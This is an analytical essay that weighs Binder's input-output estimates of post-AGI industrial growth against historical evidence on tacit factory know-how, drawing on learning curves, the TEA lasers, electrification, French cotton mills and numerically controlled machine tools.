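### How fast an automated economy could grow

Binder, a physicist by training who works for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, makes the most detailed case that physical output could grow explosively. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do human work at a competitive cost. He argues that AGI could also operate robots, since remote work already requires real-time control, spatial reasoning and continual learning. He then asks how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the work and production methods otherwise stayed the same.

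He uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, the most recent detailed set, which covers 402 industries. The economist Wassily Leontief developed this kind of table in the 1930s. Each table records what each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium. Companion tables record the machines and buildings that each industry holds.

The calculation is simplest for an imaginary economy whose only industry makes machines. Suppose that producing a dollar's worth of machines a year uses up 50 cents' worth of materials and worn-out equipment, and requires a plant worth 70 cents. The remaining 50 cents can go into more plant. If the owners keep reinvesting it, output grows at a rate of 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.71 a year, and doubles in roughly a year.

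With many industries, the mix of output matters as well, because steel makers need machines and machine makers need steel. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder looks for the largest growth rate *g* at which all industries can expand together:

*x = Ax + Dx + gBx*

Here *x* lists each industry's output. *A* gives the materials and services that industries use up, *D* the equipment they have to replace, and *B* the equipment and buildings they need, all per dollar of output. John von Neumann devised this method of finding the maximum rate of expansion.

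Robots and computing replace human labour. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working round the clock in place of labour that costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Robot labour is so cheap that the growth rate depends mostly on factories, machines and power stations. Making robots and computing ten times as expensive would not change the result much.

He finds that output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction time. Output would double every 20 months if half of it went to consumption. Today's economy would need time to reach that pace because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder estimates that energy production would double in about four years and again in another two. He thinks redesign could eventually cut the doubling time to between four and eight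 months, partly by getting rid of offices and partly by using cheaper equipment that wears out sooner.

Binder treats diffusion as a delay of "a few years", which he thinks hardly matters when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He expects AGI to enter the economy more like a wave of skilled labourers than like cars or trains, which needed roads and track. He expects people freed from other work to do the tasks that machines can't. The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti instead emphasise how such tasks limit total output.

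### What the tables leave out

The input-output tables record a steel mill's purchases but not its workers' know-how. Some of the mill's wage bill pays for experience, and Binder's calculation replaces that bill with the cost of robots and computing. In the calculation, the machines therefore come with the know-how at no extra cost.

Know-how also affects the other numbers in the tables. A mill with an experienced crew scraps less steel and stops less often, so it needs less ore and equipment for each tonne of usable steel. By using the 2017 figures, Binder assumes that automated plants will perform as well as existing plants do with their experienced crews.

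If plants in the machine-making economy had to scrap a fifth of what they made, each dollar of good machines would use up 62.5 cents and require 87.5 cents' worth of plant. The economy's doubling time would rise from about 12 months to 19. If plants scrapped half, nothing would be left to reinvest and the economy wouldn't grow. Real plants would improve with practice, but in an economy that doubles every year, half the production capacity is always less than a year old.

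Binder allows for some of this in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*. For 19 industries, including refining, chemicals and chips, he adds a delay between building a plant and getting it to work properly. He assumes AI would cut these delays to about a third, but couldn't eliminate the time a new chip plant takes to increase the proportion of its chips that work.

Another calculation in the same post depends much more heavily on lost know-how. Binder allows the automated economy to use production methods from 1947 onwards, because older factories used more labour and less equipment, which would be an advantage if labour were almost free. The 1947 tables show what a steel mill bought, but hardly anyone who worked in one then is still alive to explain how to run it, and as Wang points out, process knowledge disappears when factories close.

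Binder can fairly reply that his premise already covers learning. An AI that can do all human cognitive work can learn as a new engineer does, by reading the files, questioning the operators, watching the line and trying things. It could also share what it learned with every other copy. The operators would still be there to ask, since Binder thinks factories might employ more people in the early years of the boom. He is open about his assumption in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, where he writes that the usual forecast of slow growth amounts to predicting that full automation won't happen, which is "a claim about technology rather than economics".

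He could add that even slow learning wouldn't prevent very fast growth. Part 3 of the series includes a simple model of an economy in which new plants start producing only after a delay of *L* years. If the growth rate without the delay is *r*, the actual rate *g* satisfies

*g = r × e^(−gL)*

In the machine-making economy, *r* is about 0.71, so output doubles about every 12 months. If every new plant needed an extra year to acquire its know-how, output would double every 18 months. With five extra years per plant, it would double about every three years, still faster than any large economy has grown for long. These figures assume that all plants can learn at the same time. If they had to wait for the same few experts, the queue would get longer with every doubling.

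If we grant Binder's premise, a few extra years of learning at each plant would slow an industrial explosion but not stop it. Still, an AI able to learn a plant's know-how would need time to do so. Even the cleverest engineer has to wait for a day-long batch to finish, and the first automated plants of each type would have no other copies to learn from.

Binder's premise of AGI is harder to grant. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". Binder writes that current systems are "not close to AGI" and that he has tried and failed to automate his own job. The AI that manufacturers are installing falls well short of what he assumes. His calculation doesn't show how long missing know-how will hold those systems back, and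 the delay could be long even if he is right about what would follow AGI.

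## Where a factory's know-how is kept and how long it takes to rebuild

Where a plant keeps its know-how partly determines how long missing know-how will hold back the AI that manufacturers are installing. If the know-how is mostly in workers' heads, an AI that takes over their work has to learn it from them or rediscover it, whereas know-how built into the machines, the layout of the line and the work routines is already in place when the AI is installed. Nobody can observe know-how directly, but economists can measure how costs and defects fall as a plant gains experience, and check whether those gains last when the workers change, the product changes or production slows.

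### The learning curve

In many industries, the cost of making a unit falls by a roughly constant percentage each time total output doubles. The usual formula is

*cost of unit n = cost of unit 1 × n^(−b)*

where *b* sets how steeply costs fall. On an "80 per cent curve", every doubling of output brings the cost down to 80 per cent of what it was, which makes *b* about 0.32. If the first unit takes 1,000 hours of labour, the second takes 800, the fourth 640 and the eighth 512.

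The formula counts units and not months, so the time it takes to get good at making something depends on how often the plant makes one. Here is the same 80 per cent curve for a car plant that builds a car a minute and an aircraft maker that builds two planes a month:

| Unit | Hours of labour | Car plant gets there in | Aircraft maker gets there in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16th | 410 | 16 minutes | 8 months |
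| 128th | 210 | about 2 hours | over 5 years |
| 1,024th | 107 | about 17 hours | about 43 years |

No real car plant learns this much in a day, because engineers need time to find the cause of each fault. But the aircraft maker's difficulty is real, and the company may well stop making the model before building a thousand.

The size of the gains also varies widely. Jovanovic (1995) reports gains of a few percentage points in some tasks that people do alone and tenfold gains in group work such as assembling airframes. He adds that much of what looks like learning comes from costly investment at the start, when firms train the workforce, assign extra engineers and get new equipment running. A firm in a hurry can get through that part of the curve faster by spending more.

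Some of the apparent learning may not be know-how. A standard example of the learning curve is the Liberty ship, a cargo ship that American yards built in large numbers during the Second World War. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson 1997) used historical records to re-examine Calship, one of the largest yards. Output per worker rose impressively, but the rise was closely associated with more equipment per worker and with lower quality, measured by the chance that a ship would develop dangerous fractures. Anyone who fitted a learning curve to the hours per ship would have mistaken the effects of new equipment and lower quality for experience. So a steep curve doesn't show that a plant has built up a lot of know-how that an AI would have to acquire.

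### What a new shift inherits

A plant that adds a second shift provides a better test. The new crew uses the same line and machines but wasn't there when the first crew made its mistakes. Its defect rate should start about as high as the first crew's once did if the know-how is in the first crew's heads, and near the first crew's current rate if the know-how is in the plant.

*Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2013) uses detailed records from a major car maker's assembly plant. Defects per car fell by about two-thirds in the first eight weeks of production. When the second shift started, its defect rate was close to the first shift's almost from the beginning, so the new crew didn't have to repeat the first shift's learning. Levitt and colleagues concluded that workers had been important in acquiring the knowledge, but that most of it was not kept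 in the workers themselves.

An article from Chicago Booth, the business school where Syverson teaches, helps explain how the knowledge moved from the workers to the plant. Workers wrote what they noticed on whiteboards, and the plant built the lessons into its process. Suppose a worker notes that a door panel keeps going on crooked, and an engineer adds a bracket to hold it straight. Anyone can then fit the panel correctly without knowing there was ever a problem.

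In *An Empirical Investigation of the Microstructure of Knowledge Acquisition and Transfer*, Epple, Argote and Murphy (1996) had already studied another manufacturing plant that went from one shift to two. Levitt and colleagues cite the study as a similar finding of transfer between shifts. Epple and colleagues also separated what the plant carried forward when the second shift began from what passed between the shifts once both were running. This matters because equipment can explain a good start, but knowledge that keeps passing between crews may travel by conversation at the changeover.

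Adding a second shift is still a much easier test than opening a new plant, because the same engineers are in the building and the new crew can ask the old one questions. The car plant's results show that the know-how didn't depend on particular workers, but not that anyone had recorded it in a form software could read. Some of it was presumably in physical things like the bracket. An AI that took over inspection or scheduling at this plant would benefit from the bracket as the second shift did, but an AI designing a new plant from the old one's documents would benefit only if someone had written down why the bracket was there.

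### How fast plants forget

Know-how kept in equipment and records shouldn't fade when production slows and workers leave. How quickly a plant loses know-how at such times is therefore another clue to where it was kept.

The best-known evidence of forgetting comes from a 2000 paper by the economist Lanier Benkard on the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner. The ordinary learning curve fits the TriStar badly. The labour needed for each plane fell at first, but it rose again when production slowed in the 1970s, even though Lockheed had by then built more planes than ever. Benkard used a version of the curve in which experience decays:

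*experience next month = δ × experience this month + planes built this month*

Here *δ* is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next, and experience replaces *n* in the learning curve. Benkard estimated that about 96 per cent survived each month, which leaves about 61 per cent after a year.

At that rate, a company that builds two planes a month can never have more than 50 planes' worth of experience, because at 50 it loses as much each month as it gains. If orders fall to one plane a month, its experience gradually falls towards 25 planes' worth. On an 80 per cent curve (an illustration, not Benkard's estimate), each plane would then take 25 per cent more labour. If the company instead stopped production for a year, the labour needed per plane would rise by about 17 per cent.

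Benkard thought turnover was a likely cause, since Lockheed lost workers when orders fell and had to train new ones when orders recovered. This suggests that much more of the know-how was in people's heads at Lockheed than at the car plant. That makes sense, because a company would put less effort into perfecting brackets for a product it makes twice a month.

Other factories seem to lose know-how much more slowly. Researchers had reported rapid forgetting among the Liberty shipbuilders too, but *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) put together better data from the US National Archives, allowed for changes in the mix of ships, and found far lower rates that "may well be zero". Egelman, Epple and colleagues found no sign that knowledge depreciated in ten years of data from a maker of high-technology components. Benkard's rate is therefore a poor guide to factories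 in general, though it may be a fair one for products made slowly, by hand and with an unstable workforce.

If factories lose know-how because workers leave, software that has learned the job has an advantage. Over ten years, a company that built two planes a month and forgot nothing would accumulate 240 planes' worth of experience instead of 50. On the 80 per cent curve, it would need about 40 per cent less labour per plane. It would gain less if the design kept changing, because even perfect records of how to build the old model are only partly useful for the new one.

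### How far know-how travels

Knowledge gained from making one product may be of little use for a plant's other products, even if it stays in the plant. At the component maker, Egelman and colleagues found no significant transfer of knowledge from the main product family to the other products. Productivity also fell when buyers asked for extensive customisation. At Lockheed, Benkard found that experience with one version of the TriStar carried over only partly to the next.

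These results are consistent with those from the car plant. A bracket made to hold one model's door panel may be useless for the next model, however well it preserves what the workers learned. This is also why Toyota's engineers had to redo so much colour matching at each launch, even before anyone lost the old results. An AI system trained on one production line may likewise have to relearn a good deal when the product changes, though its earlier training could help guide what it looks for.

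A firm that moves a technology to another plant also has to deal with the differences between the plants. In a 1977 study of international transfers, David Teece put the average cost of passing on know-how at 19 per cent of total project costs. This included engineers' time, training, research staff who dealt with unexpected problems, and the extra costs of production while the new plant was getting up to speed. Teece also found that a transfer cost less when the firm had moved the same technology before, evidently because it had learned which parts of its know-how a new site would need and how to pass them on.

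This helps a company that wants to sell the same AI system to many refineries, because the tenth installation should be easier than the first. But the saving came from experience with actual transfers, so someone still has to pay for the more expensive early ones.

### Lasers that nobody could build from the papers

Harry Collins's early research on lasers shows how hard it can be to work from documents alone. He studied the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure, which a Canadian defence laboratory announced in early 1970 after keeping it secret for two years. By the summer of 1971, Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

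In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) reported that several people had tried to build a TEA laser from written sources alone, but nobody he had spoken to had succeeded, even with the help of unpublished reports. The laboratories that succeeded all had contact with a laboratory that already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or people who went to work there. They often had to go back with more questions. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

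In *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, a Physics Today interview, Collins gives an example of know-how missing from a circuit diagram. He describes a laser with a big, heavy capacitor, which somebody working from the diagram would naturally put on the bench. The lead to the top electrode would then be too long, and the laser wouldn't work. People who had visited another laboratory knew to build a complicated metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

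The people who drew the diagram could easily have written "Keep this lead short" on it, but they often didn't know which details mattered. One scientist told Collins that he had four theories of how the laser worked and that they contradicted each other. Only because of his previous experience did a scientist at the Canadian laboratory realise that another group's success depended on a property of its transformer that people had thought quite insignificant. One British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to work and gave up.

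Sometimes the written information was worse than having none. The source laboratory supplied equations for a precise curve for one model's electrodes and gave the impression that there was little room for error. One laboratory found the machining impossible. Meanwhile, another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins thought cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

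Part of the difficulty was secrecy, as it was with Chartreuse. The laboratories were competing, which was one reason they didn't cooperate. Scientists let visitors look round and answered their questions, but didn't volunteer anything the visitors hadn't thought to ask about. One described this to Collins as telling "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth".

Laboratories also had to wait for help from the people who knew how to build the laser. One of its inventors calculated that he had travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement, and requests for lectures and conference appearances stopped his development work for a year. The British defence laboratory that had helped many of the others became harder to reach as enquiries became a burden. Plants that adopt a new industrial process may also have to wait for help from the people who know how to run it.

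Collins admitted that he had picked a case that suited his argument unusually well. The laser was new, so hardly any of the know-how had yet become part of a physicist's training. The documents were also improving, and a later article gave scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. An American laboratory that decided to follow it still began by phoning its authors to check the measurements, and changed the electrode material after the call.

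An AI that had read every paper on the TEA laser in 1971 would probably have been stuck too. But someone, somewhere, already knew much of what the unsuccessful laboratories needed. Anyone who could question all the laboratories at once and get honest answers would soon have heard about the banister rail. AI seems well suited to this kind of questioning, if the laboratories or companies agree to answer.

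### Technical books and industrial growth in Japan

A 2024 paper by the economists Réka Juhász, Shogo Sakabe and David Weinstein, *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, suggests that written instructions are useful to industry, despite the example of the lasers. They asked whether countries in the late nineteenth century needed technical writing in a language their people could read to adopt the new industrial technologies.

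In the nineteenth century, very little technical writing existed outside a few European languages. Japan was the main exception, because its government organised a large effort to translate and write technical works after the country opened to the West. Translators first had to invent Japanese words for many of the machines and processes, which was the kind of costly first step that Cowan, David and Foray describe.

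Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein compared descriptions of industries with the text of British patents to find out which industries stood to gain from the new technologies. Only countries and colonies with access to technical writing shifted towards the industries that stood to gain most. In Japan, the shift appeared only after the country had about as much technical writing in its own language as Germany had in 1870.

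The timing is better evidence than a simple comparison of rich and poor countries, but it doesn't isolate the effect of books. Japan was also hiring foreign engineers, sending students abroad and building railways in those years. The books may have been useful mainly because more people could help readers apply them.

The two cases are easier to reconcile given what the readers already knew. The physicists had spent years learning about lasers and could read everything published about them, so only unpublished knowledge held them up. Most Japanese manufacturers in 1870 had no access even to the general principles. A book on how boilers worked could save them a great deal of time, although it couldn't identify what was wrong with a particular boiler.

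In this respect, a language model trained on the world's engineering textbooks is much closer to the physicists than to the manufacturers. Anyone who can use such a model already has access to most of the advantage that Japan gained from translation. The knowledge still missing is more like the detail about the capacitor lead, which written sources left out.

### Weeks, months or years

The first premise of the case for slow deployment was that much of the know-how production depends on is unwritten. None of these studies measures how much, but they are evidence against the idea that it is all in workers' heads, because at the car plant most of it had passed from the workers into the plant itself within weeks. They also suggest that a lot of unwritten know-how could be written down. The details Collins describes were slow to be noticed, but would have been easy to record after that.

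The evidence that the know-how is local is stronger. The know-how may not carry over even to other products in the same factory. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI will have to learn separately in different organisations, although the repeated transfers Teece studied suggest that each round of learning can cost less than the last.

The car plant removed most of its early defects in eight weeks. Laser builders could lose six months over a single component. An aircraft maker might need years to regain what it had lost in a slump, since it has only a couple of planes a month to practise on. These are very different kinds of work, and the range of times would probably be wider if the studies had included more failed projects.

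All of these times are for people, and AI wouldn't shorten them equally. A plant that builds a car a minute has plenty of faults to learn from, and the delay comes from working out their causes. Software that traces each fault to a particular tool or step could shorten that delay a lot. An aircraft maker builds far more slowly, so an AI might learn more than people would from each plane but would still have to wait for the next one to be built.

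Not all of this time is delay caused by missing know-how. A car maker launching a new model has to go through the first eight weeks with or without AI, and the AI may be able to learn alongside the workers.

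## Whether missing know-how slowed steam, electricity and automated machine tools

People who expect AI to change the economy gradually often point out that earlier technologies took decades to spread. American factories took about 40 years to switch to electric power, and steam took even longer to have its full effect. Unless a lack of unwritten know-how caused much of these delays, they don't suggest that it will delay AI. Factory owners also had to pay for new equipment, wait for power lines and decide what to do with engines that still worked.

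The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated in 2010 that countries had adopted 15 major technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the work to 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average of 42 years. They plotted how much each country used a technology over time, for example its telephone lines relative to its income. The curves have much the same shape everywhere, but a later start shifts a country's curve to the right, and the size of that shift gives the adoption lag. A lower curve means that the country uses the technology less intensively after adopting it.

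The 42-year average is a poor forecast for AI in factories. It measures how long technologies took to reach a country, not how long they took to spread through its industry. Lags near the slow end of the range were also ten times as long as those near the quick end. Comin and Mestieri don't try to explain the lags, so we have to look at individual technologies to find out how much of the delay came from missing know-how.

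### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In a typical American factory of 1880, one steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. It turned long steel shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). Leather belts ran from the shafts to the machines, and more belts passed through holes in the ceiling to turn the shafts on the floor above. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever order the work was done in. All the shafts turned all day, even if most of the machines were idle, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room.

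Manufacturers began to use electric motors in about 1883, but at first the motors replaced only the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts and belts. In the 1890s some factories changed to group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for its own group of machines, so one department could stop while the others kept running. Unit drive, with a separate motor on each machine, became the usual arrangement only in the 1920s. Once the shafts were gone, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead and enlarge a department without closing the rest of the factory.

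Devine, in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, gives the capacity of each source of power that drove factory machinery. As shares of the total, electric motors and steam engines compare like this:

| Year | Electric motors | Steam engines driving machines directly |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 78% |
| 1899 | 5% | 81% |
| 1909 | 25% | 65% |
| 1919 | 53% | 39% |
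| 1929 | 78% | 16% |
| 1939 | 86% | 8% |

Motors therefore took about 36 years to provide half the power, and the benefits took at least as long to appear. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that American manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than one per cent a year for about three decades, but by more than five per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. They attribute the change partly to electricity and partly to a sharp rise in wages after mass immigration ended, which led firms to choose workers more carefully and keep them longer.

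Factory owners had to discover for themselves what electricity was good for. Salesmen at first promised lower coal bills, but energy was usually 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, so even a large saving on energy barely reduced total costs. Customers then found that electricity let them make more goods. In 1901 an engineering professor, F. B. Crocker, reported that output often rose by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machines and workers.

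### Why factory owners waited

The economic historian Paul David made electrification the standard comparison for slow-spreading technologies in his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*. He attributed part of the delay to missing know-how. Engineers understood the advantages of electric factories in principle, but they still had to work out the details for many industries, and the country had to build up a supply of architects and engineers with experience designing such factories.

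Some of this knowledge depended on the particular factory. As late as 1926, a General Electric engineer said it was difficult to choose between group drive and unit drive without knowing all the operating conditions. But electricity companies had found a way to spread the expertise. In 1905 Detroit Edison began lending motors to manufacturers, with free engineering and installation. Sarah Sheridan, who ran its sales department, used engineers to sell the service, partly on the prospect of higher output. Factory owners could therefore get expert help with motors without having to train or hire engineers themselves.

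Factories had reasons besides missing know-how to delay switching to electric motors. In the early 1890s, large amounts of electricity were expensive or unavailable. In 1909, factories still generated the power for almost two-thirds of their motor capacity themselves, and utilities became the main supplier only in the following decade. Unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor, often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, in which several machines shared one, because each motor had to be big enough for its machine's heaviest load. Most machine tools in 1901 weren't designed for a motor to drive them directly.

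In their 1999 paper, David and Wright attributed most of the slow pace of electrification before the 1920s to old factories that still worked. Replacing a working steam-powered mill didn't pay, even for an owner who knew how to build a better one.

Records of individual factories in North Carolina, analysed in *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron 2025), can help check whether missing know-how slowed electrification. The share of cotton mills that used electricity rose from 5 per cent in 1905 to 83 per cent in 1926. New mills adopted it sooner than old ones, and after 1915 they overwhelmingly chose it. Of the 136 mills that opened after 1919, only 19 did without electricity. Three of those had bought an existing factory, and five were in towns where no other mill had electricity. People who built new mills presumably knew no more about electric power than the owners of old ones, but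 they had no steam engine to write off. If missing know-how had been the main obstacle, new mills should have been slow to adopt electricity too.

The first all-electric cotton mill had opened in neighbouring South Carolina in 1894. Missing know-how could therefore have been the main obstacle for new mills for about 20 years at most, and the supply of power must account for some of that time. The local power company did not begin investing in cotton mills to win them as customers until 1905. Among other kinds of factory, those within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to be electric than those over 70 kilometres away, but those in between were no more likely to be electric than the distant ones.

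Damron also found that corporations were more likely to use electricity than partnerships or sole owners, mainly because they had more capital. A mill's earlier productivity made no difference to when it electrified, which is a little surprising if only the best-run mills knew how to electrify. But he has no direct measure of know-how, and fitting motors into an old mill may have taken more skill than designing a new mill around them.

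Know-how may have affected how well mills used electricity more than when they adopted it. Damron estimates that output per worker rose by about 11 per cent when a cotton mill electrified, and mills that ran entirely on electricity were considerably more productive than those that kept some steam or water power. Owners who only added a few motors probably missed much of the gain from rearranging the work, whether because they didn't know about it or because the old shafts were in the way.

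### Steam had to become cheaper

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated in 2004 that steam added very little to British productivity growth before 1830, and that its greatest effect came about a century after Watt's invention. He attributes the delay to the engines available for most of that century, and argues that steam realised its potential only after 1850, with high-pressure engines, which got much more work out of each tonne of coal.

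Missing know-how delayed Watt at first. Nobody could bore a large cylinder accurately enough to stop steam leaking past the piston until the ironmaster John Wilkinson built a new boring machine in the mid-1770s. Watt's first commercial engines started work in 1776. That seven-year delay also had a financial cause, since Watt's first backer went bankrupt in the meantime.

Devine explains that manufacturers could change from water power to steam without redesigning the factory, because the new engine turned the same kind of shafts as the water wheel had. Yet Damron cites research showing that steam spread slowly among American manufacturers too, because they had already invested in water power and switching was expensive. A technology can therefore spread slowly even when its users have little to learn, so slow adoption is weak evidence of missing know-how.

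### French mills that nobody knew how to lay out

The clearest historical case of missing know-how comes from early French cotton mills. Before mechanisation, people spun cotton at home. The new machines needed closer supervision and water or another source of power, so owners had to bring the workers together in mills. As the economic historian Robert Allen put it, the cotton mill "had to be invented as well as the spinning machinery". Owners could buy the machines from several French makers, and the main features of the technology were well known, but France had no established way to lay out a spinning mill or manage its workers.

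Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2020), in *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*, compared surveys of French factories from around 1800 and the 1840s. Early cotton mills varied enormously in productivity, and many performed very poorly. By 1840 most of the poor performers had gone and the average mill was 82 per cent more productive. The improvement came almost entirely from bad mills closing and better ones opening. Paper mills and metalworks, which had already been organised as factories for centuries, also adopted new technology in these years. Their productivity rose by 33 and 68 per cent respectively, but the good and bad plants improved together.

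If this pattern came from people learning to run the machines, the oldest mills should have had the advantage, because they had the most practice. But Juhász and colleagues found that mills that opened later did better, even after allowing for their newer machines. Early owners chose the number of floors and the shape of the building almost at random, while later owners settled on much more similar designs. Mills close to a highly productive mill tended to be more productive, as we would expect if owners learned from their neighbours. That advantage had disappeared by the 1840s, when knowledge of how to organise a mill had spread across the country.

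Working out how to organise a mill therefore seems to have taken about three decades. Owners were already using spinning machines during that time. Missing know-how caused many of them to use the machines badly, and a good many went out of business, but it didn't stop them from installing the machines.

Trade policy affected the spread of mechanised spinning. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2014) found that during the Napoleonic Wars, mechanised spinning grew more in the parts of the French Empire that the war better protected from British competition. Protection may have given inexperienced owners time to learn, but it also made spinning more profitable for anyone who already knew how to do it.

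Like the later owners who had to rearrange their factories around electric power, the French owners needed a layout nobody had yet worked out, not know-how their workers already had. Once some had worked it out, the others could in principle have learned it from them, but by then many had already put up unsuitable buildings.

### Hiring people who have done it before

A firm that lacks experience with a new technology can hire someone who has it. Hobler (2025), in *Worker Mobility and the Diffusion of Radical Technologies*, studied how much such hiring matters for predictive AI. This is software that makes forecasts from data, and it was the main kind of AI that firms adopted in the 2010s. He used LinkedIn profiles to identify when American firms first employed AI workers, then looked at where those firms' new staff came from.

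When a firm adopted AI, it became about 15 per cent more likely to hire from firms that already used it, relative to its hiring from other firms. It began hiring more managers and other senior staff from those firms at once, and more junior staff about four years later. Hobler concludes that firms wanted people with practical experience of introducing AI as well as technical skills. That is plausible, but a company setting up a new department would need managers first anyway.

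He then built a model of the economy in which firms and workers learn from each other, and fitted it to these hiring patterns. In the model, AI takes about three years to reach 5 per cent of firms and 12 years to reach half. Nearly all firms would adopt it early on if they could find an experienced worker, but many can't. About 95 per cent of adoption involves hiring from outside. When Hobler lowered the rate at which workers change jobs to match that in many European countries, the time to reach half of firms rose from 12 years to about 20.

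Queuing of this kind, which adds eight years in the model, could turn a short delay at each plant into a long one for the economy. But the model was designed around the movement of experienced workers. It includes the running cost of the new technology but no old machinery that firms would have to write off, so we can't use it to judge whether know-how or equipment matters more. The hiring data also mostly cover professional staff in industries that rely heavily on digital technology, including some fast-growing manufacturing, and are much less informative about the people who run furnaces.

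The know-how in Hobler's study is for introducing AI, like the know-how the French owners needed to organise a mill. The automation of machine tools, which cut metal into precise shapes, is the best historical example of a different problem, in which the machine itself has to acquire the skills of the workers it might replace.

### Recording a machinist's movements

*Forces of Production* (1984), by the historian David Noble, describes two ways that engineers automated machine tools after the Second World War. In one, called record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded every movement on magnetic tape. The machine could then replay the tape to make more copies without the machinist. General Electric and Gisholt, a machine-tool maker in Wisconsin, both developed versions of this in the late 1940s. The tape was an early form of behaviour data, recorded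 without the machinist having to explain anything.

In the other method, numerical control, a programmer worked out the cutter's path from the drawing of the part and recorded it as numbers on punched tape. The idea came from John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan and wanted to cut curved shapes from calculated coordinates. The US Air Force paid for the development, and engineers at MIT demonstrated a working machine in 1952. When few manufacturers wanted to buy one, the Air Force paid for more than 100 machines for its contractors and paid the contractors to learn to use them. Numerical control became the standard, and few firms ever used record-playback for cutting metal.

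Noble argues that numerical control beat record-playback largely because managers preferred it. With record-playback, the machinist made the program and so controlled much of the pace and quality of the work. Numerical control moved programming to an office, at a time when American managers were worried about strong unions. Air Force funding also meant that numerical control, the more expensive method, didn't have to be profitable at first.

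The alternative explanation is that numerical control could do more than recording. A recording preserved the machinist's hesitations and mistakes, and it could only reproduce a part that someone had first made by hand. No machinist could easily cut the complicated curves of a new aircraft wing that way. If a designer changed one dimension, somebody had to make and record the whole part again, whereas a programmer could change a few numbers.

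Both explanations are probably partly right. The technical argument is strong for aircraft parts, but most machine shops made much simpler parts, and record-playback might have served many of them well with similar funding. It did catch on in other work, such as spray painting. In the late 1960s the Norwegian company Trallfa built a robot for painting wheelbarrows, which recorded the movements of its arm as a skilled painter guided it and then repeated them. In spray painting, a smooth human movement matters more than accuracy to a hundredth of a millimetre, and recording it means the paint shop doesn't have to work out the path mathematically.

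Engineers could record a machinist's movements within a few years of the war, so whichever explanation is right, the difficulty of capturing them wasn't what stopped record-playback. But the engineers couldn't record the judgement behind those movements. A machinist would slow the cut if a casting was harder than usual or a cutter had worn down, while the tape would play back the old movements regardless. Numerical control had the same weakness. According to Noble, some managers had hoped to run the new machines with unskilled workers, but found they still needed skilled people to correct the programs and step in when something sounded wrong.

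Numerical control also spread slowly. In the late 1970s, 25 years after MIT's demonstration, it ran only a few per cent of American machine tools. The early machines were very expensive, and programming them was too difficult for most small shops. Cheap microprocessors then made the controls much more affordable. Skilled machinists stayed with the machines, so manufacturers could use numerical control without first capturing everything those machinists knew. The know-how that hadn't been captured did more to limit how much labour the machines could replace than to delay their installation.

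### Whether AI will follow the same pattern

Missing know-how mostly doesn't explain why these technologies took decades to spread. It seems to have been a minor cause for steam. For electricity, it probably mattered most before about 1915, while engineers were still gaining experience. Old factories better explain the delay after that. In the French mills, missing know-how was very important, but it held back productivity rather than the use of the machines.

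These cases are still an incomplete guide to AI. Electric motors didn't replace the machinist's knowledge, because the machinist still ran the lathe. Electrification would have gone ahead at much the same speed whether or not anyone had written down the machinists' skills. An AI that decides how fast to cut has to acquire that knowledge, so unwritten skill could delay its deployment. Advocates of a gradual transition could fairly say that the history understates how much missing know-how could slow AI.

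However, AI can help people learn to use it, which no earlier technology could do. A factory owner in 1900 who wanted to rearrange a plant around electric motors had to find an engineer who had done it. A manufacturer today can ask a language model how other plants have introduced AI, and the same model can advise thousands of firms at once. This could shorten the queue for experienced staff in Hobler's model, since the predictive AI he studied couldn't explain how to install it. The advice will be less useful where firms keep their experience to themselves, or where nobody has yet worked out what to do.

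AI could also speed up the search for better ways to organise production. Software can compare thousands of layouts in a simulation before anyone builds one, which would have saved some French mill owners from ruin. But it can't rebuild an existing factory. A scheduling program added to an old production line may be like the motor in the basement at Taftville, which was quick to install but left the rest of the mill unchanged.

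Comin and Hobijn's 2010 study found that newer technologies have generally reached countries sooner than older ones. Comin and Mestieri, whose data include industrial technologies such as spinning machinery, found that adoption lags had fallen most in the countries that used to be slowest. But as these lags fell, the gap between rich and poor countries in how intensively they used each technology widened. On average, non-Western countries used a technology about half as intensively as Western ones. AI could likewise reach most of the world's factories within a few years and still be used very little in many of them.

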